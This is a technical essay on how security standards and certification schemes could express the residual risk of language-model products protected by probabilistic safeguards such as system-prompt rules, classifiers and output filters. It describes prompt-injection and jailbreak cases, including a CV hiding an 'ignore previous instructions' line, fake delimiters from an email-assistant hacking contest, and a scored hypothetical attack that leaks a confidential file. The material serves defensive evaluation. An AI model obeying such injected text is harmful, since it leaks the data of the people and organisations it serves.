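# How security standards should describe the residual risk of language-model components with probabilistic safeguards

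## What are probabilistic safeguards, and what is residual risk?

A probabilistic safeguard is a defence that stops an attack only with some probability. Companies that build products on large language models depend heavily on such defences. They write rules for the model in plain English, run classifiers that look for hostile text, and filter the model's output, but each of these misses some attacks. Security standards mostly developed around controls that either enforce a rule or have a fault somebody can repair. In these standards, residual risk is the danger that remains once the defences are in place. This risk is hard to describe for probabilistic safeguards because nobody can list the attacks that will get through.

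### How a language model works inside a product

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same input can produce different answers. The rest of the product is ordinary code.

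Take an email assistant that a company gives its staff. It reads incoming mail, searches the mailbox and can send messages. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built a simulated assistant much like it for a public hacking contest, with a database of emails, a search component, a language model and a tool for sending mail. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant what a supplier wrote about a delivery date. Roughly this happens:

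1. The assistant's code opens the model's input with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer about the assistant's job and its limits.
2. The code adds the employee's question.
3. A search program, the retriever, finds emails that seem relevant, and the code pastes their text into the input as well.
4. The model produces its output, token by token.
5. The code reads the output. Ordinary text goes to the employee's screen. If the output has the form of a tool call (the name of the sending function, a recipient, a message), the code runs the function and an email goes out.

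After a tool call, the code can feed the result back into the input and run the model again. Engineers call a system that runs in this loop an agent. Step 5 turns text into an action, often without a human reading the text first.

By step 4, the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the supplier's email have become one sequence of tokens. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology traces many weaknesses of these products to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions (NIST, 2025). David C goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), arguing that the model only predicts the next token and that "data" and "instructions" do not exist inside it.

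Both sources compare this with SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. NIST notes that the underlying flaws are similar. David C agrees but thinks the comparison misleads engineers about the remedy. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the commands and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers do put markers between the parts of the input, but the markers are tokens too, and they affect the model only because of its training. The top teams in the email contest often put imitation markers in their emails so that the model would treat the text after them as a new request from the user.

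### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its provider's rules. For example, the developer of a homework helper might instruct the model, in the system prompt, to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil then asks the model to play a teacher reading the answer key aloud to a colleague. If the model gives the solutions, the pupil has jailbroken it.

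A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction, against the interest of the developer or user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter never sees the line, but the model may act on it.

The two attacks differ in who carries them out. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In the CV case the user is the victim, and the attacker needs no access to the product at all, only control over a document that the model will read. NIST sorts attacks along the same line: it treats jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack and calls the CV sort "indirect prompt injection". (NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by users, so the bare phrase has a wider sense in its catalogue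 than it has here.)

For the email assistant, injection is the more worrying of the two, because anyone who knows an employee's address can put text in front of the model. The employee only has to ask for a summary of the morning's mail. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C believes that a developer can fix the classical kind, but that a language model is "inherently confusable".

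### Three safeguards for the email assistant

The company protects its assistant with three safeguards: a rule in the system prompt against sending confidential files outside the company, a classifier that checks incoming emails before the model reads them, and a filter on the model's output.

The system-prompt rule is a sentence at the top of the input, and no code checks whether the model follows it. Like any text in the input, the rule shifts the probabilities of what comes next, making rule-breaking output less likely. Some developers also train their models to prioritize such instructions. But later text in the input can shift the probabilities back. For example, an attacker might write that the recipient is a contractor the company has already cleared, or that the file stopped being confidential last week. Because the model samples tokens partly at random, the same email can fail on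 the first try and succeed on the second.

One of the more elaborate versions of the rule that Abdelnabi and colleagues used is called spotlighting. Code wraps the emails in delimiters with a random ending, replaces the spaces between words with a short random string, and adds an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text. The marking is mechanical, but whether the model follows the instruction is as uncertain as with the simpler rule.

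The classifier is a program, usually a trained model in its own right, that reads an email and returns a score *s*. The score is higher for text that resembles the attacks in the classifier's training data. The developer chooses a threshold *t*. If *s* ≥ *t*, the code withholds the email from the model, and otherwise it lets the email through. The classifier can therefore go wrong in two ways, and each has a rate:

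- missed-attack rate = the share of attacks with *s* < *t*
- false-alarm rate = the share of harmless emails with *s* ≥ *t*

Lowering *t* catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless mail, and raising it does the reverse. If *t* is low enough, the classifier blocks every email and the assistant is useless. In practice, some attacks score no higher than some harmless emails, so no threshold brings both error rates to zero. One email that succeeded in the contest reads like a note from a harassed colleague. The writer asks for a confirmation to be sent to a contact, complains that his boss is shouting at him, and promises pizza and beer that evening. A threshold low enough to block this email would probably also block many emails from real colleagues.

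So the developer has to decide which error to limit first. Abdelnabi and colleagues limited false alarms by setting each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of the harmless texts in their calibration data, and accepted the resulting rate of missed attacks. Even 5% is high for an office, where an employee who receives 60 harmless emails a day would lose three of them.

A company can also estimate its false-alarm rate more reliably than its missed-attack rate. It has plenty of harmless mail to test on, and staff complain when messages go missing. The missed-attack rate depends on which collection of attacks is used to measure it, and next month's attackers may write emails unlike those in the collection.

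The third safeguard, the output filter, checks what the model has produced before the code shows the text to the employee or runs a tool call. Some output filters are classifiers with a score and a threshold, as above, but the company has chosen one that matches patterns. It blocks any outgoing message that contains the word "confidential", the code name of a current project or a string of digits in the format of an account number. It does not block a message in which the model has summarised the secret file in its own words, translated it into Portuguese or written the digits as words.

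### Why a filter without randomness still counts

A pattern-matching filter gives the same result every time it checks a given message. It still counts as probabilistic because nobody knows whether the next attacker will hit on a message that passes. David C notes that attackers have endless ways to reword a blocked phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". Most classifiers are similar, since they normally give the same email the same score each time. "Probabilistic" therefore refers to incomplete coverage as well as randomness. Of the company's three safeguards, only the system-prompt rule clearly involves both.

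A deterministic control, the opposite of a probabilistic safeguard, is ordinary code that enforces a stated rule whatever the model outputs. One example is a permission check that refuses every recipient outside the company's own domain. Whether a safeguard counts as deterministic depends on which rule somebody claims it enforces. The pattern filter is a deterministic control if the claim is that no message containing the word "confidential" leaves the company, but it provides only part of the protection claimed if the claim is that no confidential information leaves. A supplier can switch from the first claim to the second without lying about the software, which is one reason the wording of a security claim matters.

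Standards often use a single word for all of these safeguards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines guardrails as constraints or rules that control and limit an AI system's outputs and behaviours, "ensuring safety, reliability, and alignment" with guidelines. This definition covers both the permission check and the sentence in the system prompt, but "ensuring" is too strong for the sentence in the system prompt and accurate for the permission check only within its rule.

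### Residual risk, and who accepts it

*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the guidance on security risk known as ISO/IEC 27005, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. The definition comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2009), a general vocabulary also called Guide 73, which ISO withdrew in November 2023. The current vocabulary is ISO's *Risk management* (2022), or ISO 31073.

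American usage is close to this. NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* gives three definitions from different documents. Two describe the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures or controls. The third describes the risk that remains after the organisation has documented and performed its responses, which makes a written record part of the definition.

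ISO/IEC define "risk treatment" as any process that modifies a risk, and installing a safeguard is only one option. The company could avoid the risk by not deploying the assistant, or remove a source of it by taking away the sending function. It could use the classifier to make a successful attack less likely, or reduce the harm from one by denying the assistant access to the most sensitive mailboxes. It could share the risk with an insurer. It could also keep the risk, provided the decision to do so is informed.

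This vocabulary suits probabilistic safeguards fairly well. ISO/IEC define a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and note that controls may not always have the intended effect. A classifier that misses some attacks therefore still counts as a control. Under another note, residual risk can include unidentified risk, which covers attacks that no tester has thought of.

In the same vocabulary, the level of a risk combines the consequences of an event with its likelihood. A missed-attack rate is one contributor to likelihood, along with how often attackers try and how readily the model follows attacks that get past the classifier, and it does not measure consequences. ISO/IEC allow an organisation to express likelihood either as a measured frequency or as a judgement in words, such as "unlikely".

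Residual risk also depends on whose protective measures are counted. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user has added all of theirs. ETSI similarly distinguishes developers, who create or adapt an AI system, from system operators, who put it to use in their own organisation. If the company bought its assistant from a supplier, the supplier's account of residual risk describes the product as delivered. The company may since have connected it to a shared drive or put a permission check in front of the sending function, and either change alters the residual risk.

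Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC define risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk" and note that accepted risks stay subject to monitoring and review. A risk owner is the person or body with the accountability and authority to manage a risk, a definition that ISO carried over from Guide 73 into its current vocabulary almost unchanged. The comparable role in US federal agencies is NIST's *authorizing official*, a senior official who formally assumes responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. David C warns risk owners, among others, that prompt injection will remain a residual risk.

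In the company with the email assistant, the risk owner might be the head of IT, who has to accept the risk of events like these. A stranger's email scores below the threshold. A few days later, an employee asks about an invoice, and the retriever brings the email into the model's input. The model follows the stranger's instructions despite the rule in the system prompt and drafts a message containing the substance of a confidential file. The wording matches none of the filter's patterns, so the message goes out. ISO/IEC call such a sequence, from first cause to unwanted consequence, a risk scenario, and the head of IT can follow it without any training in machine learning. She will want to know how likely it is. The definitions require her decision to be informed, but they do not specify how good the evidence of that likelihood must be.

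## What do formal security evaluations demand of a safeguard?

The head of IT needs evidence about the assistant that does not come only from its supplier. The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, specify what that evidence should look like. The supplier states a security claim in a fixed form, an independent laboratory tries to break the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. The scheme does not bar probabilistic safeguards, but it makes strong claims about them difficult.

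### From a security claim to a verdict

An evaluation starts with the security target, a document in which the supplier states what the laboratory will examine, which threats the product faces and what the supplier assumes about the product's environment. For the email assistant, one threat might be that a stranger's email causes it to disclose a confidential file, and one assumption might be that the company's administrators are honest. A trade body or a government can write a similar document, called a protection profile, for a class of products such as databases, and suppliers can base their security targets on it.

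The supplier then lists functional requirements, which state what the product must do. The supplier takes these from the standard's catalogue, or writes new ones if the catalogue has nothing suitable, and must also explain how they counter every threat. According to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), the requirements need only leave the threat "sufficiently diminished". A classifier that stops most hostile emails might meet that condition, though the board does not define "sufficiently".

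A newly written requirement must also be measurable, so that the evaluator can show whether the product conforms. "The assistant shall block prompt injections" would be hard to measure, because no list of prompt injections is complete. "The classifier shall withhold at least 95% of the emails in test collection T" is measurable, but it applies only to collection T.

Assurance requirements set how much evidence the supplier must provide and how closely the evaluator must study it. The evidence includes design documents, manuals, the supplier's own tests and its procedure for fixing flaws. The standard groups assurance requirements into packages, from EAL1 to EAL7. A product evaluated against a higher package has been examined more closely but is not necessarily safer.

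One assurance requirement in the Common Criteria, vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), has the evaluator look for weaknesses as an attacker would. It has five levels. In CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual for evaluators, higher levels require a more thorough search and a product that withstands a more capable attacker. At levels 1 and 2, the evaluator needs to know roughly what circulates on security mailing lists and in bulletins. From level 3, the search extends to conference papers and university theses, where researchers publish many attacks on language models. At levels 4 and 5, the evaluator plans the search in advance and works through all the design evidence. Penetration tests then show which suspected weaknesses are real.

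### How evaluators score an attack

CCMB measures an attacker's capability as attack potential, a sum of points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months; then 10, 13, 15 and 17 for three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
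| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing an attack and carrying it out. "Restricted" knowledge is what a supplier shares under a non-disclosure agreement. The window of opportunity is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product, and "moderate" if the attacker needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples. If the window is too short for the attack, as when a key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks, the evaluator treats the weakness as impossible to exploit.

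The total then decides the verdict:

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential needed | AVA_VAN levels that the product fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–9 | Basic | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4, 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | none |

Suppose a supplier claims level 3. If the evaluator breaks the product with an attack rated at 12 points, the weakness is exploitable and the product fails, however many other attacks it stopped. If the lowest-rated successful attack scores 14, the weakness is residual. The evaluator knows about it, but exploiting it takes a more capable attacker than the product has to withstand, so the product passes.

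The term "residual vulnerability" is narrower than "residual risk" because it covers only weaknesses that someone has noticed. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) does not require evaluators to test those that only an attacker above the assumed level could exploit.

The supplier chooses the level, unless a protection profile fixes it. *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages, Version 2.0* (2026), which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified, requires level 5 for security chips. Elsewhere the choice can be fairly free. For modules that extend a protection profile, CCMB reminds evaluators that any explanation of the chosen assurance requirements is acceptable if it is coherent and has no obvious inconsistencies. Buyers therefore have to ask at what level a product "passed".

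CCMB concedes that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. The values above come from the 2022 edition, but ISO/IEC (2026) published a new edition in May that makes the formerly advisory annex on vulnerability assessment binding. Evaluations under the 2022 edition still produce certificates, such as the one dated 18 July for a Saab product, listed in sec-certs' *TactiGuard PG* (2026).

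### Scoring a bypass of the email assistant

Suppose an outsider finds a wording that gets an email past all three of the company's safeguards and makes the assistant send him part of a confidential file. He knows language models well but doesn't specialize in attacking them. He works for six days on a trial copy of the same product, using public information and an ordinary laptop. Then he sends the company four emails in one afternoon, and the fourth succeeds.

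He scores 1 point for taking six days, 3 for being proficient and 1 for needing an afternoon's access. Using public knowledge and standard equipment adds no points. The total of 5 is rated Basic, so the assistant fails at every level of vulnerability analysis.

The verdict would be different if the bypass were harder. Suppose it takes an expert (6 points) a month (4) and requires a technical document that the supplier shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3). With the same easy access (1), the total is 14. The assistant would then pass at level 3, with the bypass as a residual vulnerability, and fail at level 4.

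Once the expert posts his wording online, a layman can paste it into an email the same afternoon, and the score drops from 14 to 1. The assistant, which had passed, now fails, although its code hasn't changed. CCMB recognises the general problem that an attacker needs little expertise once others have built the tools and given them away.

Smartcard evaluators deal with part of this by scoring an attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compared the two methods in slides from May. The general method gives up to 19 points for time. The smartcard method gives up to 6 for the time needed to identify an attack and up to 10 for the time needed to exploit it. That split would show that the expert's bypass is hard to find but takes almost no effort to repeat. GlobalPlatform's attack experts also list several things that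 don't fit the ratings well, including remote attacks, software-only evaluations and attacks in several parts, and they call the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". A prompt injection is remote, needs only software, and may work against every customer of the same product.

Randomness in the model helps the defender little if an attacker can keep trying. If the first outsider's wording works only once in 50 tries and he sends ten emails a day, he succeeds after five days on average. His total time rises to 11 days (2 points) and his access becomes "moderate" (4 points). With 3 points for proficiency, he scores 9, which is still Basic. This assumes that nobody at the company notices the failed attempts. Blocking a sender after three suspicious emails would change the calculation. CCMB leaves "unlikely chance occurrences" out of the basic scoring model, although an evaluator may cite them to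 justify a different rating.

The methodology does cover mechanisms that an attacker can beat by luck. Its worked example is a PIN of four to six digits. Earlier editions of the Common Criteria rated such mechanisms separately for "strength of function". The system forbids repeated digits and simple runs. The evaluator assumes the worst case, four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 PINs, less 14 runs, or 5,026. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits the attacker to about 60 guesses an hour. The attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, and CCMB gives the attack a single point.

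So the PIN does very badly, but the evaluator could calculate this without guessing a single PIN. He can't do the same for the classifier, because nobody can count the hostile emails that would get through or say how quickly an attacker will find one. He has to search for one himself. If he finds nothing, the classifier may be strong, or he may not have thought of the right attacks.

### Could any of the safeguards be a reference monitor?

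Computer security also has a stricter test for the mechanism that enforces a rule. To qualify as a reference monitor, the mechanism must run every time somebody attempts what the rule governs, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. Common Criteria evaluators test the first two conditions when they look for ways to bypass or tamper with a product. CCMB defines tampering broadly, as any attack meant to influence the behaviour of the security functions.

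A permission check that refuses outside recipients can meet all three conditions. The developer puts it in the one function that sends mail, no email can alter the code, and a reviewer can read it in a few minutes.

The system-prompt rule meets none of these requirements convincingly. The developer's code places the rule in every input, but nothing checks messages against it before they go out. Outsiders cannot edit the rule, but any email the model reads can change its effect, which is close to tampering in CCMB's sense. The rule is one line long, but carrying it out depends on the whole model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that developers arrive at the behaviour of machine-learning systems by experiment. The inner workings stay opaque, and they think this rules out the kind of understanding that justified confidence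 requires.

A reviewer should assess the classifier's judgement separately from the code that calls it. The calling code, which withholds an email if *s* ≥ *t*, can pass the test. The reviewer would check that attachments, calendar invitations and the results of earlier tool calls all go through the same code, that outsiders cannot change *t*, and that the code withholds an email if the classifier crashes. If so, the reviewer can confirm that every email that reaches the model has scored below *t*.

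A reviewer cannot verify that the classifier will score hostile emails above *t*. One reason is size, since many classifiers have millions of parameters. But even a tiny classifier could not be verified, because the reviewer needs a specification to compare it with, and nobody has an exact rule that separates a prompt injection from a colleague's odd request.

The pattern-matching output filter can pass the whole test and still let out a paraphrase of the secret file. If the code checks the subject line, body and attachments of each message, no message can bypass the filter, and its patterns are few enough to read. Replacing the patterns with a classifier might catch some paraphrases, but the filter's decisions would then be as hard to verify as those of the classifier on incoming mail.

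### Three claims an evaluator could examine

A supplier could claim that a safeguard prevents X, that it resists attackers up to level Y, or that a filter is present and somebody has tested it. Buyers may find all three claims equally reassuring, but each needs different evidence.

| Part of the assistant | "Prevents X" | "Resists attackers up to level Y" | "Is present and was tested" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
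| System-prompt rule | No | In principle, but a cheap bypass is likely | Yes |
| Code that calls the classifier | Yes, if X is an email reaching the model without a score below *t* | Yes, for the same X | Yes |
| Classifier's judgement | No | In principle, if evaluators find no bypass within level Y | Yes, for a named test collection |
| Pattern-matching output filter | Yes, if X is a listed pattern leaving the company | For leaks in general, in principle, but a cheap bypass is likely | Yes |

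A claim that a safeguard "prevents X" allows no exceptions, so a single counterexample refutes it. CCMB defines "ensure" as guaranteeing a strong causal link between an action and its consequences, and uses "help ensure" when the consequence is not fully certain. By that usage, most of the guardrails that ETSI defines as "ensuring" safety only help ensure it.

The most interesting claim for probabilistic safeguards is that they resist attackers up to level Y. An evaluator can refute it only by finding a bypass within reach of attackers at or below that level. A developer could therefore honestly make the claim for a classifier with known gaps, provided that exploiting any of them takes an attacker above level Y. But even AVA_VAN.1 requires that no successful attack score below 10, and only attack tests can show whether a particular classifier meets that requirement. The claim also needs a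 date, because publishing a bypass can quickly reduce the effort needed to use it.

A supplier can truthfully say of almost any safeguard that it is present and was tested, even if the testers tried only twenty copies of one well-known attack. The claim becomes useful to the head of IT once the supplier adds what the testers tried and how often they got past the safeguard.

### Assurance cases

A Common Criteria evaluation ends in a pass or a fail at a chosen level. An assurance case gives the supplier more freedom. It is a structured document that starts from a claim about a system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured if there are good reasons to believe that it will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, such as at most once in a million demands. The claim can therefore include a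 failure rate, which is necessary when a safeguard is known to miss some cases.

For the email assistant, the top claim might be that a stranger's email will not cause the assistant to send a confidential file outside the company. The argument could then run as follows:

- Every outgoing message passes through the permission check. The evidence is a review of the code.
- The check refuses every recipient outside the company's domain. The evidence is a review of the code and a set of tests.
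- No email can add an address to the check's list of exceptions. The evidence is the configuration of the server and an attempt by testers to do it.

The classifier would support a more modest claim, that the model seldom reads a hostile email. The evidence would be the classifier's missed-attack rate on a named collection. If that evidence proved worthless, the top claim would still hold.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour arguments of this kind. They place assurance cases on a spectrum by how much each relies on the AI parts behaving well. At one end, which they call the dependability perspective, the case doesn't rely on this at all and depends instead on simpler guards around the model. At the other end, the trustworthiness perspective, it relies fully on the AI parts because of their careful training, testing and internal guardrails. A case based on the classifier alone would belong at this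 second end. They doubt that such cases can justify much confidence, because they consider testing alone "insufficient for anything more than everyday risks".

They also admit that a pure version of their approach is often not achievable, since many guards need AI to perceive what is going on. For example, a guard on the email assistant can check the recipients without interpreting the message, but it has to interpret the message to check whether it gives away a secret.

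The main objection to assurance cases is that they can rationalise weak evidence. The people who write them usually want the product to ship and know the conclusion before they start. Suppose the classifier stopped 970 of 1,000 test emails. A sympathetic author writes that it blocks the great majority of attacks and that real attackers are less skilled than the testers. A sceptical reader asks how many of the emails were variations on one idea, and whether anyone adapted an attack to this particular classifier. Both can present their view as an orderly argument with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report a related criticism of the trustworthiness perspective, that it often fails to assess realistically the potential harms or the confidence needed that they will not happen.

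The objection is serious. The Common Criteria are less exposed to it because one sufficiently easy attack is enough to defeat the supplier's argument, however well written it is. A supplier can add a similar test to an assurance case by stating in advance what finding would defeat each claim and paying an independent team to look for it. Without such a test, a case for a probabilistic safeguard depends heavily on its author's good faith.

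### Has anyone certified a language-model component?

As of late 2026, no protection profile or Common Criteria certificate appeared to cover a language-model component, though a certificate could have gone unnoticed in a national scheme's list. Product names are a poor guide to what was evaluated. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Common Criteria Certificate Oracle AI Database 26ai* has "AI" in its title, but it classes the product as a relational database management system, evaluated at EAL2 against a protection profile for databases.

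Work on the standards is at an early stage. In March 2026, the working group on security evaluation asked its editors to produce, by 12 June, a first working draft of ISO/IEC 26160, a project to extend the Common Criteria and their methodology to AI functionality, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026). The same group was already revising a draft of ISO/IEC 25959, on attack potential for deep learning, and calling for further attack scenarios. ISO/IEC describe that standard as a scoring table for image recognition, in uses such as face recognition and autonomous driving, and allow its use in other fields. It is doubtful how well the table would suit an email classifier.

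Some practitioners have already developed their own modular protection profile for machine-learning systems in general. The programme of ICCC, the Common Criteria conference in Rome from 28 September to 1 October 2026, included a talk on it.

In the meantime, a supplier could seek a certificate for the assistant's login and permission code and leave the model outside the target of evaluation. The certificate would be valid, but the head of IT would have to read the security target to learn that the evaluation did not cover the model, which reads the mail.

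## How do standards treat other safeguards that fail at a known rate?

A four-digit PIN can be guessed on the first try, and a fingerprint reader occasionally unlocks for a stranger. Standards bodies have accepted both for decades, usually with a limit on how often the failure may happen. Their rules for PINs, passwords, biometrics and safety hardware are the closest precedents for a rule about prompt-injection classifiers. Some of these rules would work for the email assistant, but others depend on facts about PINs and hardware that don't hold for language models.

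### A strength rating for PINs and passwords

Up to version 2.3, the Common Criteria had a separate rating for mechanisms that an attacker can beat by guessing. Common Criteria (2005) explained that even if nobody can bypass, switch off or corrupt a security function, a weakness in its underlying concept may still let somebody defeat it. For example, flawless PIN-checking code still accepts a correct guess. Suppliers therefore claimed a "strength of function" for such mechanisms, defined as the minimum effort assumed necessary to defeat the function by attacking its mechanism directly (Common Criteria, 2005).

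The claim had three grades, based on attack potential, the score for an attacker's effort and skill. SOF-basic meant adequate protection against casual breaches by attackers with low attack potential, SOF-medium against intentional breaches by attackers with moderate potential, and SOF-high against planned or organised breaches by attackers with high potential. A supplier could also claim a specific figure. The claim was based on a quantitative or statistical analysis, and the evaluator had to confirm that the claim was correct.

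The evaluators' manual for the same version used the same PIN example as the current manual, with 5,026 possible PINs and an average guessing time of about 42 hours. Common Criteria (2005) gave the attack 0 points for finding the weakness, because it was obvious, and 11 for exploiting it over several days. On the scale used then, a total between 10 and 17 meant resistance to low attack potential, so the PIN rated SOF-basic at best. In the 2022 manual, the same attack scores a single point, so the PIN fails at every level of vulnerability analysis. The scale changed while the PIN stayed the same, so a rating such as "basic" means little unless the supplier also names the edition.

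The 2005 manual also covered products that lock an attacker out after a few guesses. Their rating depends almost entirely on the chance that one of those guesses is correct. For example, if the terminal locked permanently after five wrong PINs, the attacker's chance would be 5/5,026, or about 1 in 1,000. Under the manual, an access control function could rate SOF-high even if its password mechanism rated only SOF-medium, because the lockout belongs to the access control function.

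Version 3 of the Common Criteria dropped the separate strength claim. *Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update*, a summary from June 2005, describes merging strength analysis into vulnerability analysis as part of a general effort to cut redundant evaluation work. Similarly, the US evaluation scheme's guide, NIAP's *Transition Guide Summary of changes in the CC/CEM from v2.3 to v3.1* (2008), says that suppliers no longer make a strength claim but evaluators should still consider how well each function resists attack. Neither document suggests that anyone had come to distrust statistical claims. However, buyers lost information because a security target no longer has to state how strong a guessable mechanism is.

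### The guessing limits in FIPS 140-2

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), the US standard known as FIPS 140-2, limited the chance that someone could guess their way into hardware or software that encrypts data. A single random login attempt had to have less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success, and all the attempts possible in one minute had to have a combined chance of less than 1 in 100,000.

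A supplier could show compliance with a short calculation. In Juniper's *Understanding FIPS Authentication Methods*, the maker of network equipment assumes 96¹⁰ possible passwords, or roughly 7 × 10¹⁹. Its software adds a growing delay after failed logins, so an attacker does best to disconnect after four failures and start again. This allows about 9.6 attempts a minute, which Juniper rounds down to 9. The chance of success in a minute is then 9/96¹⁰, far below the limit. (Rounding down favours the supplier, though it makes no difference with numbers this small.)

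The limit is per minute, so it doesn't cap an attacker's chance of success over a longer attack. If a product only just met the limit, an attacker who guessed continuously for a week (10,080 minutes) would have about a 10% chance of succeeding. The owner would still need a lockout or an alarm.

FIPS 140-3, the successor, takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. NIST replaced that standard's annex on authentication with its own document, SP 800-140E, and NIST's validation programme may replace the whole annex with its own list of approved mechanisms. NIST can revise such a list more easily than a federal standard, but a buyer who wants to know what a certificate implies about the risk of successful guessing now has to look up the list that applied when the certificate was issued.

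### Biometric error rates and spoofing tests

Nobody can calculate how often a fingerprint reader will confuse two people, so laboratories measure it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for logging in without passwords, certifies biometric components based on such tests. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) limits both the false accept rate, the share of attempts by the wrong person that succeed, and the false reject rate, the share of attempts by the right person that fail.

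At the highest level, called BioLevel 2+, the laboratory tests 245 subjects. The false accept rate must be below 1 in 10,000 and the false reject rate below 5%. Both limits apply to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, a range around the measured rate that allows for chance in sampling. A product whose measured rate is just under a limit can therefore fail, so the FIDO Alliance expects suppliers to aim well below the limits.

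The supplier chooses the threshold at which the reader accepts a match, but the laboratory has to measure both error rates at the same threshold. Otherwise a supplier could report false accepts from a strict setting and false rejects from a lenient one.

BioLevels 1 and 2 require only 25 test subjects, but the document is inconsistent about the false accept rate for level 2. The summary table requires a rate of 1%, while a later clause requires less than 1 in 10,000. The table's figure is more plausible because 25 subjects form only 300 different pairs, too few to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 10,000, and the table separately requires the supplier to document a rate of 1 in 10,000 from its own tests.

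In all these tests the "impostor" presents their own finger or face. The FIDO Alliance calls this a zero-effort attempt and warns that the false accept rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. The laboratory therefore tests spoofing separately, using 15 subjects and 14 types of fake, six easier and eight harder to make. At BioLevel 2+ the reader may accept up to 7% of fakes, which is 700 times its limit for zero-effort impostors.

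The FIDO Alliance has changed its spoofing limit considerably. A draft from January 2018 required every type of fake to succeed less than half the time, with a limit of 20% for most types. The 2020 version set a limit of 7%, and a year later the alliance added a lower level with a limit of 15%. In August 2023 it added deepfake videos to the tests.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing spoof detection, now also discourages suppliers from reporting only the more favorable error rate. Its 2023 revision introduced a measure that combines accepted spoofs with rejected genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*. A reader that rejects everyone accepts no spoofs, but it would score poorly on this measure because it also rejects every genuine user.

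The US government has also tightened its guidance. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that a draft of NIST's new digital identity guidelines lowered the permitted false match rate, which is closely related to the false accept rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The part on authentication, SP 800-63B-4, is now final and supersedes the old edition, according to its front matter.

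The second draft was milder on spoofing. It said that systems "should" detect spoofs and accept fewer than 15% of them, but it required testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3. FaceTec, a face recognition supplier, objected and asked NIST to require an accept rate of 0.0. No laboratory test could show that the true rate is zero, only that no spoof succeeded in that test.

### Random and systematic failures in IEC 61508

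IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep machines and industrial plants safe, such as one that shuts down an overheating boiler. It separates failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded, such as when a relay's contacts weld together. A systematic failure follows from a definite cause, such as a line of code that misreads temperatures above 200 degrees, and recurs until somebody changes the design or procedures.

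Engineers assign probabilities to the random failures. The standard has four safety integrity levels. For a system that rarely has to act, the average chance of a dangerous failure on demand must be between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at level 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at level 4. For a system in continuous use, the rate of dangerous failures per hour must be between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ at level 1, and between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at level 4.

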